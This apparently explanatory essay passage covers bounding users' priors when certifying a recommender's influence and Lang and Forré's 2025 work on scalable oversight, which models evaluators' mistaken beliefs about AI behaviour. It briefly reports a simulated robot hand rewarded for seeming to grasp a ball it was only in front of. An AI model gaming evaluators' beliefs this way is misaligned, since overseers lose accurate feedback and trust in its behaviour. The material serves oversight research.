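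A verifier could use the same calculation on purchases made before a chatbot existed. With a cutoff of 50%, the range of possible priors is always 50 points wide, whatever share of people buy. Data on more than two actions can narrow the range. In one of Rosenthal's examples, a third of people take each of three actions, and they switch between actions at beliefs of 50% and 67%, so the prior must lie between 39% and 72%.

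Even that range is too wide for most certificates. The method also assumes that people share the same preferences, that the verifier knows them, and that the prior matches the real frequencies. It therefore bounds a shared prior, and if users have different priors, it reveals little about any one user's prior.

With only two states, the lowest prior is the worst one for the sender, so planning for it covers the whole set. Rosenthal proves that this breaks down with two actions and three or more states, unless everyone in the data took the same action. Suppose a supplement may be harmful, useless or effective, and buying it is worth −2, −1 or 1 to the user. If half of people bought it in the past, both of these priors fit the data:

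| Prior | Harmful | Useless | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Second | 0% | 75% | 25% |

Under the first prior, the seller's best plan is to recommend every supplement that isn't harmful. Useless and effective supplements are equally common among these, so users are just willing to buy, and half of them do. Under the second prior, the same plan recommends everything, but three quarters of the supplements are useless, so nobody buys. The plan fails even though the second prior, which moves probability from harmful to useless, looks more favourable.

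A verifier may not be able to prove a guarantee by testing only the worst prior, because with three or more states there may not be one. Rosenthal shows that extra data can restore a worst prior. The simplest kind is the frequency of each state in which people would rather not act, here the harmful and useless supplements.

### A model rich enough to contain the person

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) addresses the related problem of learning what people value from their ratings of an AI system's behaviour when those people may be wrong about what the system did. In an early experiment cited in the paper, evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes believed that the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

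Their model describes behaviour by features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. Each feature has a value to the person, and

the person's rating = sum over features of (believed strength × value)

the real worth of the behaviour = sum over features of (actual strength × value)

Someone who knows the believed and actual strengths can work backwards from the ratings to the values. The ambiguity is whatever the ratings leave open about the values, and a model with no ambiguity is complete. For example, suppose a reviewer rates four pieces of code and notices no security flaws, though one piece has a flaw. The ratings are the same whether the reviewer hates flaws or loves them. Adding a fifth piece with a flaw that the reviewer notices reveals which is true, even if the reviewer still misses the other flaw.

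The person's real belief model is usually unknown, so Lang and Forré propose using a richer one that covers it. One model covers another if every set of values in the second has a counterpart in the first that produces the same ratings and the same real worth. They prove that if the covering model is complete, any values in it that reproduce the ratings also give the correct worth of every behaviour, so the researcher doesn't need to find out which belief model the person really has.

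Making a model richer can add ambiguity, because a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the one it covers. In one of their examples, an evaluator watches a hand press a button on a small grid from a viewpoint that hides whether the hand is in the upper or lower row. If a model lets mirror-image positions have different values, the ratings can't determine those values, because a reward for one position and an equal penalty for the other cancel in every rating. Requiring mirror images to have the same value removes the ambiguity, and the model still covers the evaluator's. A verifier faces the same tradeoff with a set of priors, since a larger set is more likely to include the user's prior but leaves more posteriors possible.

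Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model whose internal features may include the ones people use. The proposal still needs testing, and it would recover the person's values but not their beliefs. A model with a single feature, "goodness", can always reproduce someone's ratings and values, so reproducing them doesn't show how that person thinks.

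A check on influence can use the strategy of estimating only quantities that are the same under every remaining model, such as how much more weight users gave to a trial than to a customer review.
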